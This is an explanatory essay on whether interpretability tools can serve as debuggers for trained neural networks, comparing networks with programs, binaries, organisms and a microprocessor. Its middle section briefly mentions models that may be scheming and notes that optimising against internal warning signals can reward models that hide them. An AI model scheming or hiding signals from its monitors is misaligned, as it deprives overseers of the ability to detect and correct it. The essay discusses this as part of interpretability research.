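# Can interpretability tools be treated as debuggers for trained neural networks?

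## What debugging is, and what a trained network is

Debugging means finding out why a program does something it should not and changing the program so that it stops. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the kind of system behind chatbots and image classifiers, and researchers often present its tools as debuggers for these networks. How good the comparison is depends on what a trained network is and on what programmers do when they debug, which involves much more than looking inside a running program.

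### One wrong line

Suppose a school marks its students out of 10. It wants a program that averages a student's marks and returns a pass for any average of 7 or more. That is the program's specification: a statement of what a system should do, against which anyone can judge its behaviour. A programmer writes this, in Python:

```
def average(marks):
    total = sum(marks)
    count = len(marks) - 1
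    return total / count

def result(marks):
    if average(marks) >= 7:
        return "pass"
    return "fail"
```

A teacher enters 4, 6 and 8. The average is 6, so the student should fail, but the program returns "pass". The bug is in the third line, which subtracts 1 from the number of marks. The program therefore divides the total of 18 by 2 and gets 9, which is high enough to pass. Perhaps the programmer was thinking of the variance of a sample, where dividing by one less than the count is correct. Whether the line is right depends on the specification.

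Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary for such cases in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. In the marks program, the fault is the "- 1", the errors are the count of 2 and the average of 9, and the failure is the word "pass" on the teacher's screen.

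The distinctions matter because a program can have a fault without an error, or an error without a failure. Given marks of 8, 9 and 10, the program computes an average of 13.5, which is impossible on a ten-point scale, but still correctly returns "pass", so the fault has produced an error but no failure. Given a single mark, the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. Avižienis and colleagues call the fault dormant until somebody runs the function. They also allow that a program can do exactly what its specification demands and still fail, because the specification may describe the intended function badly. If the school meant the final exam to count double but never wrote that down, inspecting the code won't reveal the mistake.

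Ko notes in *Debugging* that people use "bug" for the incorrect code, for the behaviour when that code runs, and for the trouble that follows in the world. Textbooks also disagree on what terms should replace it. Ko calls the fault described above a "defect" and the error a "fault".

### Debugging as experiment

The first step is to reproduce the failure by finding inputs that reliably trigger it. The next is to reduce those inputs to the smallest set that still does. The marks 4 and 6 still give a wrong "pass" (the program gets 10, the true average is 5), while 4 alone causes the crash instead, so two marks are the smallest case of this failure. But most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, according to Avižienis and colleagues, meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are very hard to reproduce.

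The next step is to find the cause. In *Scientific Debugging*, the software engineering researcher Andreas Zeller advises programmers to treat a failing program as if it were a natural phenomenon, since the failure has just shown that their understanding of the program is wrong. Following the ordinary scientific method, the programmer observes the failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause that fits the observations, and tests a prediction derived from it. If the prediction holds, the programmer refines the hypothesis; if not, they replace it. They repeat this until the hypothesis can't be refined further.

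Zeller's own example is a program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. Zeller first checks whether the zero is really in the computer's memory or the printing code is at fault, and finds that it is in memory. The next hypothesis is that the data are correct until the sorting routine starts. Inspecting the data at that point refutes this, because the list already holds 11, 14 and a stray 0, and the variable for its size is 3. Zeller pauses the program there, changes the size from 3 to 2 by hand, and lets it continue. It then prints 11 and 14. It is then easy to trace the wrong size back to the line that passed it, which lacked a "- 1" (the opposite of the fault in the marks program).

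Looking at the memory showed a wrong size in the same run as the failure, but only changing the size by hand, with everything else left alone, showed that the failure depended on it. Zeller distinguishes four ways of reasoning about a program: deduction from the code, which needs no runs; observation of one run; induction from several; and experimentation, where the investigator controls the runs. The hypothesis that survives testing is the diagnosis. It has to explain earlier observations and predict later ones, including that the failure disappears after the repair.

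In the marks program, the repair is to delete "- 1". A careful programmer then saves the pair 4 and 6, with the expected answer "fail", as a regression test, which is run again after every later change to catch the old fault if it returns. Zeller warns that a successful fix does not show that a program is correct, and that in larger programs one must also check that the fix introduces no new problems. This fix introduces one for a student with no marks. The faulty program divided 0 by -1, got zero and returned "fail", while the repaired program divides 0 by 0 and crashes. The repair is still right, but it exposes a gap in the specification, because nobody at the school said what a student without marks should get.

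### What the instruments show

Instrumentation is anything that records or exposes a system's internal state while it runs. The MIT CSAIL course notes *Debugging and Profiling* cover the usual kinds, all of which would work on the marks program.

A print statement after the third line would display the value of `count` on every run. A log records the same kind of information, but with severity levels and a separate destination. Programmers usually add logging ahead of time, so the evidence may already exist when the teacher complains. A breakpoint halts the program at a chosen line, where a programmer can read any variable, including those nobody thought to print, and then move forward one instruction at a time. A stack trace lists the function calls in progress at some moment, typically a crash. For the student with one mark, it would list `result`, then `average`, and point to the division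 in line four, although the fault is in line three. A profiler measures where time or memory goes, often by sampling the call stack every millisecond or so. It would not reveal this fault, because a wrong division takes as long as a right one.

Observing a program can also change its behavior. Some faults depend on timing, and adding a print statement may slow the program enough that the failure disappears.

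The larger limitation is that no instrument contains the information that `count` should have been 3. The printout shows only that it was 2, so somebody has to know the correct value. Zeller describes a technique called algorithmic debugging that makes this dependence explicit. A tool works back through a failed computation and prompts a person to judge whether each intermediate result is correct. For a small sorting program, these judgments are easy, and a few of them isolate the fault. For a compiler, as Zeller notes, the person might have to judge whether four megabytes of executable code are correct, and nobody has shown the technique to be effective on real-world applications.

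Fixing a bug also requires understanding the code. Ko cites a study of bug fixes in open-source operating systems in which 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never read the source files they changed.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. It works in stages called layers, and each layer contains units that each produce one number. People choose the architecture, which is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the connections between them. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by, together with constants it adds (strictly "biases", but usually counted among the weights). The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, which are the intermediate results, change with the input.

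Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook, use a network with two layers to compute "exclusive or", or XOR. The input is two digits, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first layer is "hidden", meaning that it lies between input and output, and has two units. Both add the two digits together; the second unit then subtracts 1. Any negative result becomes 0. The output layer takes the first unit's activation and subtracts twice the second's. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Feedforward Neural Networks*, set out every intermediate value:

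| Input | Hidden sums | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

One can read this network almost like code. The first unit counts the ones. The second is above zero only when both digits are 1, and the output layer uses it to cancel the count. The network is this readable because people picked the weights by hand. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville say that training would usually not produce such clean whole numbers, and that other sets of weights solve the problem equally well.

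Training starts from small random weights and training data, here inputs paired with the outputs they should produce. A formula called the loss turns the gap between actual and desired output into a single number, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that number. In *Worked Example*, Piamsa-nga carries out two such adjustments on an XOR network with the same layout but a different activation formula, which keeps every unit's result between 0 and 1. For the input 0, 1, the hidden activations are 0.574 and 0.500, and the output is 0.524 when it should be 1. The loss is half the squared gap, 0.113. Calculus then gives each weight a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. For the weight between the first hidden unit and the output, the gradient is −0.068, so raising the weight lowers the loss. The training program multiplies the gradient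 by a step size of 0.5 and subtracts the result from the weight, which moves from 0.300 to 0.334. Seven of the nine weights change in this step.

With the new weights, the same input gives 0.548, and the loss has fallen to 0.102. But the output for the input 1, 1, which should be 0, has got worse, rising from 0.529 to 0.552. Piamsa-nga's second adjustment uses that input, and the weight that had just risen to 0.334 falls to 0.292. Training consists of a great many such adjustments, which push the weights in different directions. Nobody decides that a given weight should be 0.292, and no comment explains why it has that value.

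When training data don't include correct answers, a developer can let the network produce an output, such as a move in a game of Go, and score the outcome. This score is called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high scores more likely.

### Two things to debug

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed treating a neural network's weights as code. He called the code that programmers write line by line "Software 1.0" and the weights, which no human writes, "Software 2.0". People specify a goal and a rough skeleton of the program (the architecture), and an optimisation procedure searches for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy likened this to compiling a dataset into a working program. He also predicted that most developers would edit and grow datasets while a few maintained the training code.

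"Debugging a model" can mean debugging the training pipeline or debugging the learned function. The training pipeline is the human-written code, data, labels and rewards that produce a trained network. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained weights compute.

The pipeline is ordinary software and has ordinary faults. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview from a software engineering laboratory, lists a badly chosen step size, wrongly scaled data and a loss that does not match the task. A person can correct each of these at a specific place in a file. That place may be hard to find because one symptom can have many causes, so the laboratory has built tools to find it. One tool, DeepLocalize, records the values that pass between layers during training and uses their history to identify the layer or setting responsible.

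The learned function has no such lines. The marks program did have a faulty line, although it returned its wrong "pass" several lines away from it. The same overview therefore overstates the contrast when it describes a conventional program as failing "at a line you can point to". Zhang, in *Interactive Debugging and Testing Support for Deep Learning*, illustrates the lack of such lines in a network with a grid of decimal numbers and asks where in it one would set a breakpoint.

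Stopping a network midway is easy, and the activations 0.574 and 0.500 are no harder to print than `count` was, but nobody can say what they should have been. As Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain, training data specify what the output layer must produce but not what any hidden layer should do. The person answering questions during algorithmic debugging would therefore be unable to say whether an activation was correct.

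Often there is no complete specification for the outputs either. A four-row truth table fully specifies XOR, but many tasks have no equivalent. In an example from Zhang's slides, a model classified a Reddit comment as positive in tone even though it called somebody naive and disingenuous. Most readers would call that a failure, but none of them could write a rule that determines the tone of every possible comment. Developers have examples and their own judgement of particular cases, and Ko observes that people can identify a defect only to the extent that the requirements are clear.

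An engineer can easily look for a fault in a trained network when the fault is in its training data. Suppose someone preparing the XOR data types a 1 where the last row should have a 0. The training code runs as its programmer intended, and a successful run produces a network whose weights fit the data but compute "or". An engineer could inspect every activation and find a clear mechanism for computing "or", but the fault would still be in the data file.

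In his essay, Karpathy proposed fixing a network that fails on rare cases by adding labelled examples of those cases. He also called for a development tool that would work on datasets, perhaps by flagging examples that may be mislabelled, based on the network's losses. Neither proposal involves reading weights. Zhang's tool, DeepSeer, does start inside the network, condensing a text classifier's internal states into a small diagram that a person can follow. In one of Zhang's cases, a user began with a misclassified sentence, and further investigation led to the word "quarters" and an imbalance in the training examples that contained it.

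## Comparing a trained network to a program, a binary and an organism

Karpathy called a network's weights code, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. Researchers have proposed more careful comparisons, some from software and others from biology, where people study working systems that no engineer designed. The comparison people choose affects what they expect interpretability to deliver.

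### Recovering the variables of a binary

Programmers write source code, and for many languages a compiler then translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. The translation normally discards comments and variable names. A compiled version of the marks program would still divide by the wrong number, but instead of the name `count`, a reader would find only an instruction that subtracts 1 from the value at some location in memory. Reverse engineers start from a binary and work out what the program does.

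Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, takes this as the model for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out a network's computations step by step. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), gives these correspondences:

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
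| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation, or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

"Parameters" means weights, and "neuron" means unit, the term used in the description of the XOR network. The first hidden unit in that network holds something like a variable, the number of ones in the input.

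Olah argues that an image classifier has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by checking its answers one at a time. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits. One could study only tiny networks, or only a network's behaviour near a single input, which is roughly what saliency maps do when they highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the output. Reverse engineers instead study a program's code, which is a finite description of its behaviour. The marks program accepts lists of any length, yet a person can understand what it does with all of them from a few lines. A network's weights are also a finite description, though there may be hundreds of billions of them. Operating systems are very large too, and Olah notes that people often manage to understand those eventually.

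Olah argues that there are too many inputs to consider even if only realistic ones matter, since any object could enter any photograph from any side. He was once invested in narrowing the inputs this way, which does leave far fewer of them.

But the instructions mean little by themselves. `y = x + 5` is uninformative unless you know what `x` and `y` stand for. Similarly, the −2 in the output layer of the XOR network makes sense only if you know that the second hidden unit is above zero when both digits are 1. So understanding the weights requires understanding the activations, and a layer of a large network has thousands of those, which brings back the original problem. Programmers cope with millions of bytes of memory by dividing it into variables they can think about separately. Olah concludes that finding the equivalent pieces of a network is arguably the central task of interpretability.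 These pieces, called features, are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as directions in activation space (weighted combinations of a layer's activations). Olah admits that a satisfying definition of a feature is surprisingly hard to find. For example, it should include a car detector but exclude an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats.

Features may be easy to find. Processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep one thing in each byte. The formula that turned negative sums into 0 in the XOR network likewise acts on each unit separately, and Olah thinks this often encourages training to line up features with single neurons. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, although *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the researcher Nick Cammarata now disputes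 how common this is.

The analogy is weakest in assuming that a network has variables to find. A reverse engineer looking for `count` is looking for something a programmer had in mind, but nobody planned a network's features, and they may not resemble separate named quantities. *The world inside neural networks* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, collects cases where they don't. For example, networks represent the days of the week as a loop and the years of history as a smooth curve. The loop takes up at least two directions, none of which means "Tuesday" on its own. One could still call the whole loop a variable, but a tool that looked only for single directions would split it into pieces.

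Olah's table also has no row for a specification, a fault or a repair. Someone who reverse engineered the marks program would learn that it divides by one less than the number of marks, and might well think this was deliberate.

### From print statements to a debugger

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work, at a time when some researchers have moved to more modest methods with quicker results. Gao compares gaining this understanding to switching from print statements to a debugger. Each print statement yields a few bits of information, and together they may give a misleading picture. Programmers who then open a debugger discover that they had been making many wrong assumptions. Gao expects this to matter most when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour,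 for example when it may be scheming (appearing to cooperate while pursuing other aims).

Gao uses a second software analogy to explain why a repair needs understanding. Most computer users have at some point fixed a program by changing vaguely relevant settings until it worked. Such a fix may stop working at any time, because nobody knows why it worked. Gao thinks the same is true of methods that correct a model's behaviour without explaining it, and that knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to carry over to future models that differ from today's.

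An ordinary debugger is useful largely because the compiler saves information linking memory addresses to names and lines in the source code. Without that information, the debugger shows numbers at addresses. A trained network comes with no such information, so someone would have to find Olah's variables before Gao's debugger could display them.

Gao doesn't suggest anyone has built this debugger yet. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by predicting the feature's activations from the explanation alone, putting the predicted values into the network and checking whether it still performs as well. To test a circuit, a set of components that supposedly produces some behaviour, they alter everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of these kinds that researchers can think of,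 so researchers measure progress with weaker tests.

A commenter under the post objected that Gao's arguments were about debugging while the goal was something else, and that "a vision for debugging would look quite different". The commenter then considered successively weaker versions of full understanding. If it means that some person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because models take in much of the world's detail, which is more than a human mind can hold. In a weaker version, the person only has to answer one question at a time, with plenty of time for each. But a perfect answer would still require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, which again involves all the detail. The weakest version accepts answers that are well supported but unproven. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this version, but has been discouraged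 by "self-repair", where other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, and by components that work against the answer the rest of the network is producing. The commenter also thinks that anyone pursuing this version is really doing the modest kind of interpretability, even if they describe it more ambitiously.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. The commenter likes most of the research Gao recommends and agrees that much of it is more likely to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter defended Gao's goal on debugging grounds, arguing that the modest methods tend to find a warning signal inside a model and then optimise against it, which rewards models whose signal is hidden. Someone who understood what had gone wrong could fix the cause, and might also be harder to fool.

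Still, the objection is correct about debugging. The programmer in Zeller's sorting example had to find one wrong variable and the line that passed it, and could have fixed the program without knowing how the sorting routine compares two numbers. Debugging starts from a failure and requires only enough understanding to fix it. In a badly tangled program, that may mean understanding much of the code, but the programmer doesn't have to set out to understand all of it.

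Another proposal is to make "debuggability" the goal of interpretability research. This would mean localising a failure to a specific mechanism, intervening on that mechanism with predictable results, and certifying that the intervention preserves the desired behaviour. All three apply within a bounded domain, which is an exactly defined set of inputs.

The XOR network is small enough to illustrate these demands. Suppose its output layer multiplies the second unit's activation by −1 when it should use −2. The network then returns 1 for the input 1, 1, so it computes "or". The domain is the four possible inputs. To localise the failure, an engineer checks whether it can occur without the suspected mechanism, or the mechanism can operate without the failure. The second unit is above zero only for 1, 1, which is also the only input with a wrong output, so the mechanism and the failure always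 occur together. The intervention is to change −1 to −2. The network then returns 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs, which certifies the repair because no other inputs exist.

Large networks have too many possible inputs to test one by one, so certifying them requires mathematical proof, usually using software that can analyze every input in a domain at once. The proposal therefore rules out any promise that a model will never produce harmful output. Similarly, engineers can prove that particular routines in a web browser never misuse memory, though nobody can prove that the whole browser will never crash. Even this limited proof is a higher standard than everyday debugging, where a programmer who deleted "- 1" and saved a regression test would usually be satisfied.

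Companies have also started to use the comparison in marketing. Goodfire advertises its product Silico with the line "Build AI models the way you write software". The company says customers can use it to debug failures, check whether a prediction rests on real understanding or on an accident of the dataset, and run a "health check" for problems such as undertraining. The same page calls the product's automated researcher a "model neuroscientist", so the advertising combines terms from software, medicine and neuroscience.

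The slogan is not literal. Goodfire's essay *intentional design* calls it a misconception that the company wants to write networks by hand. In the workflow advertised for Silico, a developer who finds a problem in the learned function can change the training data, the training objective or the architecture. Developers could already change these parts of the training pipeline, and Goodfire offers to show them which change to make.

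### Studying models as organisms

Other researchers think a trained network is better compared to an organism than to software. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes a small but growing group who study large language models, the networks behind chatbots, as biologists might study an unfamiliar animal. They observe a model's behaviour, trace signals through it and map which regions do what, without assuming that it follows a tidy logic. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, describes models as grown rather than built. Futurism quotes Batson as saying that the work is "not like math or physics".

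Jeffrey reports a finding that shows why this attitude can help. A model used different internal mechanisms for the statements "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red". A programmer would expect the model to store the colour of bananas once and check both statements against it, and might spend a long time looking for a record that doesn't exist. A biologist would be less surprised, since evolution doesn't select for storing things only once.

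Futurism compares tracing a model's computations to the way doctors study brain activity with MRI scans. It also compares sparse autoencoders to organoids, the miniature organs that biologists grow to study full-sized ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The organoid comparison is loose, because the autoencoder rewrites the model's activations and is not a small version of the model.

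Comparing interpretability tools to scanners and microscopes understates how much access engineers have to a network. An MRI scanner measures blood flow, an indirect and blurry sign of what neurons are doing, whereas an engineer can record every activation in a network exactly, repeat the run, and change any number along the way. The comparison may also make the remaining work sound easier than it is, by implying that a sharper image would be enough.

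### An experiment on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested standard methods of brain research on a system whose wiring was fully known: the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon through a light microscope, and mapped all 3,510 of the main transistors (tiny electrical switches) and their connections. The resulting simulation was exact enough to run old video games, and every transistor and wire in it could be inspected.

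Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the results against how it actually works. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each.

First, an algorithm sorted the transistors in part of the chip into several types by their connections, although they are all physically the same type. The groups reflected real differences in how the transistors were used, but they did not explain how the processor works.

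Neuroscientists often learn about a brain region by studying what an animal can't do when that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did this to the chip one transistor at a time, forcing each into its "on" state and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. Those 186 are parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add two digits, which only one game happened to need while starting up. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

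Recording activity without interfering was no more reliable. How often a few transistors switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to particular images. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. A statistical method for inferring which parts influence others found some true connections, but for *Pitfall* it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, influences the other registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these correctly matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but they explained little about how the chip processes information.

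*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering and uses it to ask whether examining a processor is the best way to infer the processes that govern behaviour.

The experiment is a reason for caution about both kinds of analogy. The chip was digital, deterministic, completely recorded and open to any intervention, so complete access is clearly not enough to understand a system. Researchers who disable part of a network and find that one ability disappears may have found the equivalent of a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording think their results would have been more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which operation the chip was performing, for instance by making it repeat the same sum. Interpretability researchers have more of this control than neuroscientists, since they can give a network any input, including pairs that differ in a single word.

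The experiment also supports Olah. The methods failed to recover the adders, registers and other units that let an engineer describe the chip without mentioning transistors. Jonas and Kording say a theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. It isn't clear that this remedy is available for networks. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that describing a chip module by module works because the chip has modules, and that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised that way. Nobody knows this about large trained networks either.

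The methods may still be useful for debugging. Jonas and Kording were inspired by biologist Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 question of whether a biologist could fix a radio, but their own experiment tested understanding, not repair. Suppose a chip with one transistor stuck on could start the other two games but not *Donkey Kong*. Their table of damaged transistors would narrow the candidates from 3,510 to at most 186, even if nobody knew what any of them does. The example applies only partly to trained networks, which don't usually fail because one part has broken, but it does show that locating a fault is different from understanding a system.

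### Whether networks are too complex to explain

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the mechanistic programme more thoroughly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and weak interactions, and that scientists don't study such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. People can't explain many of their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no good reason to assume that a network's reasoning consists of steps a human could grasp.

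They also argue that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fits in about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, something far smaller could presumably replace it. A brief description can cover the main patterns, but it leaves out rare and awkward cases. Much of the model's size is there to handle those cases, and the danger often lies in them.

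Their remaining argument is the track record. Saliency maps looked convincing until a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers randomized some of a network's layers. Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025 the company deprioritized sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns so far as roughly nonexistent. They would rather start from patterns across many neurons, which researchers can identify and then amplify or suppress without tracing any circuit. They think even the popular phrase "MRI for AI" supports their approach, because MRI shows which brain areas are active but can't follow a thought from neuron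 to neuron.

The most direct reply is *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Stanford's Christopher Potts. It argues that networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and biologists have not given up on living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, but the microprocessor had the same advantages, and the methods that Jonas and Kording tried still failed to explain how it works. Determinism makes experiments clean, but researchers still have to find the right units to experiment on.

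The argument from size is strong against anyone who wants a short explanation of a whole model. Olah never promised one, and expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. The argument is weaker against debugging, because an engineer who wants to know why the marks 4, 6 and 8 produced a "pass" needs to explain only that one result. That explanation can be short even when the program is enormous. It may be long in a network, where thousands of small contributions can add up to one output, but the size of the weights file doesn't determine its length. Debugging also starts with the case that went wrong, so the explanation can't leave that case out, however rare it is. The argument does apply to rare cases that nobody has noticed yet.

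In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Been Kim, then an AI researcher at Google Brain, suggested a more modest aim, which is that people may need to understand a network only well enough to use it safely. Kim would rather cut down a tree with a chainsaw than with a handsaw, which is easier to understand but takes five hours. Kim doesn't need to fully understand how the chainsaw works, because the manual covers how to avoid losing a finger.

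Kim's own method shows what "well enough" might mean. Suppose a network classifies images of cells as cancerous or not, and a doctor wonders whether it considers fused glands, which doctors look for. The doctor collects perhaps 20 images that contain them. The method then estimates whether this concept raises the network's probability of predicting cancer, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It rejects concepts that have no more effect than a random one. The doctor can also test concepts that should not matter. If "blue" gets a high score, the network is probably relying on a tint in some of the images, which is a fault. The method cannot determine that blue should be irrelevant, so a person has to supply that part of the specification.

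The chainsaw comparison is misleading in one respect, because whoever wrote the manual could rely on engineers who understood the saw and how it injures people. Nobody understands a large network that well, so its manual has to come from testing and partial methods such as Kim's, and it may omit dangers nobody has thought to look for.

### What people expect of a bug

Outside research, comparing neural networks to software can do harm because software is so familiar. The public has learned over decades that bugs can do terrible damage and that programmers can fix them, though sometimes slowly and at great expense. People may naturally conclude that when a chatbot misbehaves, an expert can find the mistake and correct it.

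Failures of a large model usually come from its training data, often from the combined effect of a large share of it, so most have no single mistake to find. Nobody has read all of that data. FineWeb, a popular public dataset, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Engineers can rarely say which texts caused an error of logic, and they usually respond by training on more data and hoping for improvement. They can sometimes trace a failure to its source, as Zhang's "quarters" case showed.

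People also expect a bug to stay fixed. When a programmer deletes "- 1" from the marks program, that fault is gone unless somebody puts it back. When engineers retrain a model, they can check that it no longer misbehaves on the prompts they try, but another prompt may bring the old behaviour back. Tests can't prove the marks program correct either, but its programmer can read the repaired line and see why it works for any student who has marks, which nobody can do with a retrained network.

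A chatbot also doesn't behave the same way every time. Most companies add some randomness to their chatbots' answers, and a change as small as a missing question mark can lead to a different reply. Engineers with access to the model can remove most of the randomness, so it mainly affects outsiders trying to reproduce a failure. Large conventional programs also have faults that are hard to reproduce.

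The hardest difference to dismiss is that developers can't guarantee a trained network will do what they specify. A software company can agree with a client on what a program should do and then write code to do it. AI developers can train a model towards narrow goals that they can test, such as producing working code, but they can't rule out that it will advise a user to commit a crime. People have also repeatedly discovered abilities in released models that the developers didn't know about.

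The comparison with software therefore holds to very different degrees for different parts of a program:

| In a program | Nearest equivalent in a trained network | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training code and training data | Partial | People edit both to change the network, but neither states what the weights compute. The weights themselves are more like a binary, and no readable original of them ever existed. |
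| Variable | Feature | Partial | Some directions in activation space track a meaningful property. Nobody named them, researchers have to search for them, and some properties form loops or curves. |
| Line | A single weight | Absent | A line carries out a step that a programmer chose. Training sets all the weights together, and one weight seldom has a purpose of its own. |
| Breakpoint | Stopping after a layer to read or change activations | Close | Engineers can do this exactly and as often as they like, although they rarely know what the values should have been. |
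| Specification | Labelled examples, rewards and written guidelines | Partial | These settle particular cases or state general aims. Only tiny tasks such as XOR have a complete specification. |
| Patch | Retraining, or changing weights directly | Partial | Both can remove a failure. Either may also alter behaviour on unrelated inputs, and nobody can read the change to check. |

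## Deciding whether a model that works has a fault

Suppose a ranger wants a network that tells wolves from dogs in photographs with at least 90% accuracy. A developer trains one and tries it on a test set of 1,000 photographs that weren't used in training. The network gets 950 right. It has beaten the ranger's target and nothing has crashed, so it isn't obvious that there is anything to debug.

The network works when measured against the test set. But the ranger wants to use it all year round and may have supplied only winter photographs, so it could pass the test and still not do what the ranger intended. A better network might also be possible, perhaps one that gets 980 of the same photographs right. A model can therefore work correctly and still be suboptimal if "correctly" means passing a test set or doing what the designer intended, but not if it means matching the best achievable model.

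Whether such a shortfall is a fault is a harder question. Some philosophers have argued that even ordinary software cannot malfunction.

### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish two ways a manufactured thing can go wrong. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a windscreen wiper that has cracked with age. It misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable and unwanted side effect. One of their examples is an oven that cooks well but scorches the floor because its makers left out a heat shield. By this standard, a chatbot that answers correctly but keeps bringing up goblins, as some of OpenAI's did, misfunctions.

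Neither idea fits a copy of a program very well. An old wiper is worse than other wipers of the same model, but all copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy can be worse than the rest unless the hardware is at fault. Floridi and colleagues imagine a program that should multiply two numbers but was mistakenly written to add them. Every copy adds perfectly, and the mistake is the designer's. Similarly, the marks program always divides by one less than the number of marks. Their real example is a 2008 patch for the online game EVE Online, which used the name of a file that the operating system needed to start. Thousands of computers would no longer start, but every normal copy of the patch had this side effect.

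Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole program can misfunction by comparison with another. Suppose one word processor restarts whenever a user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a rival with the same functions does not. The first is misfunctioning in a loose sense. If there is no rival, one can compare it with a possible program that meets the same general specification without restarting. They doubt that this is genuine malfunction, since the cause is always a mistake in the design or the specification.

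The argument is partly about words. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, writing "add" for "multiply" puts a fault in the program, whoever is to blame. But the argument also includes the substantive claim that every software failure not due to hardware results from a designer's error. De Haas and Houkes (2025) object in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that this treats software as a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. Real software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and programs besides the engineer take part in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore get worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

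Some of the original argument carries over to trained networks. The XOR network that learned "or" from a mistyped label matched its training data exactly. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) agree that mistakes in the training data or the training program are design errors. But they point out that a learned model has no functional specification of its own, because its function results from running the training program on the data. They therefore assess the data, the training program and the model together.

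They also add two kinds of error to the older account. A prediction error is a wrong output, and some are inevitable because training only approximates the desired function from a limited number of examples. So one wolf labelled as a dog does not prove that the model has a fault, unlike the one wrong "pass" from the marks program. The other kind, an error of justification, is a right output for the wrong reason.

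The claim that copies cannot differ also needs qualifying. Copies of one weights file are identical, but two training runs of the same pipeline with different random starting weights produce different networks. Buda and colleagues note that models with equal test performance can contradict each other on individual cases. One run might therefore produce a dysfunctional network, meaning one that is worse than its developers could reasonably expect from that pipeline. A defender of the claim could reply that the starting weights are part of the design, but nobody chose them for their effect.

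Comparing a program with a possible better one carries over most easily. For networks, it has a mathematical form.

### How far a network is from the best possible one

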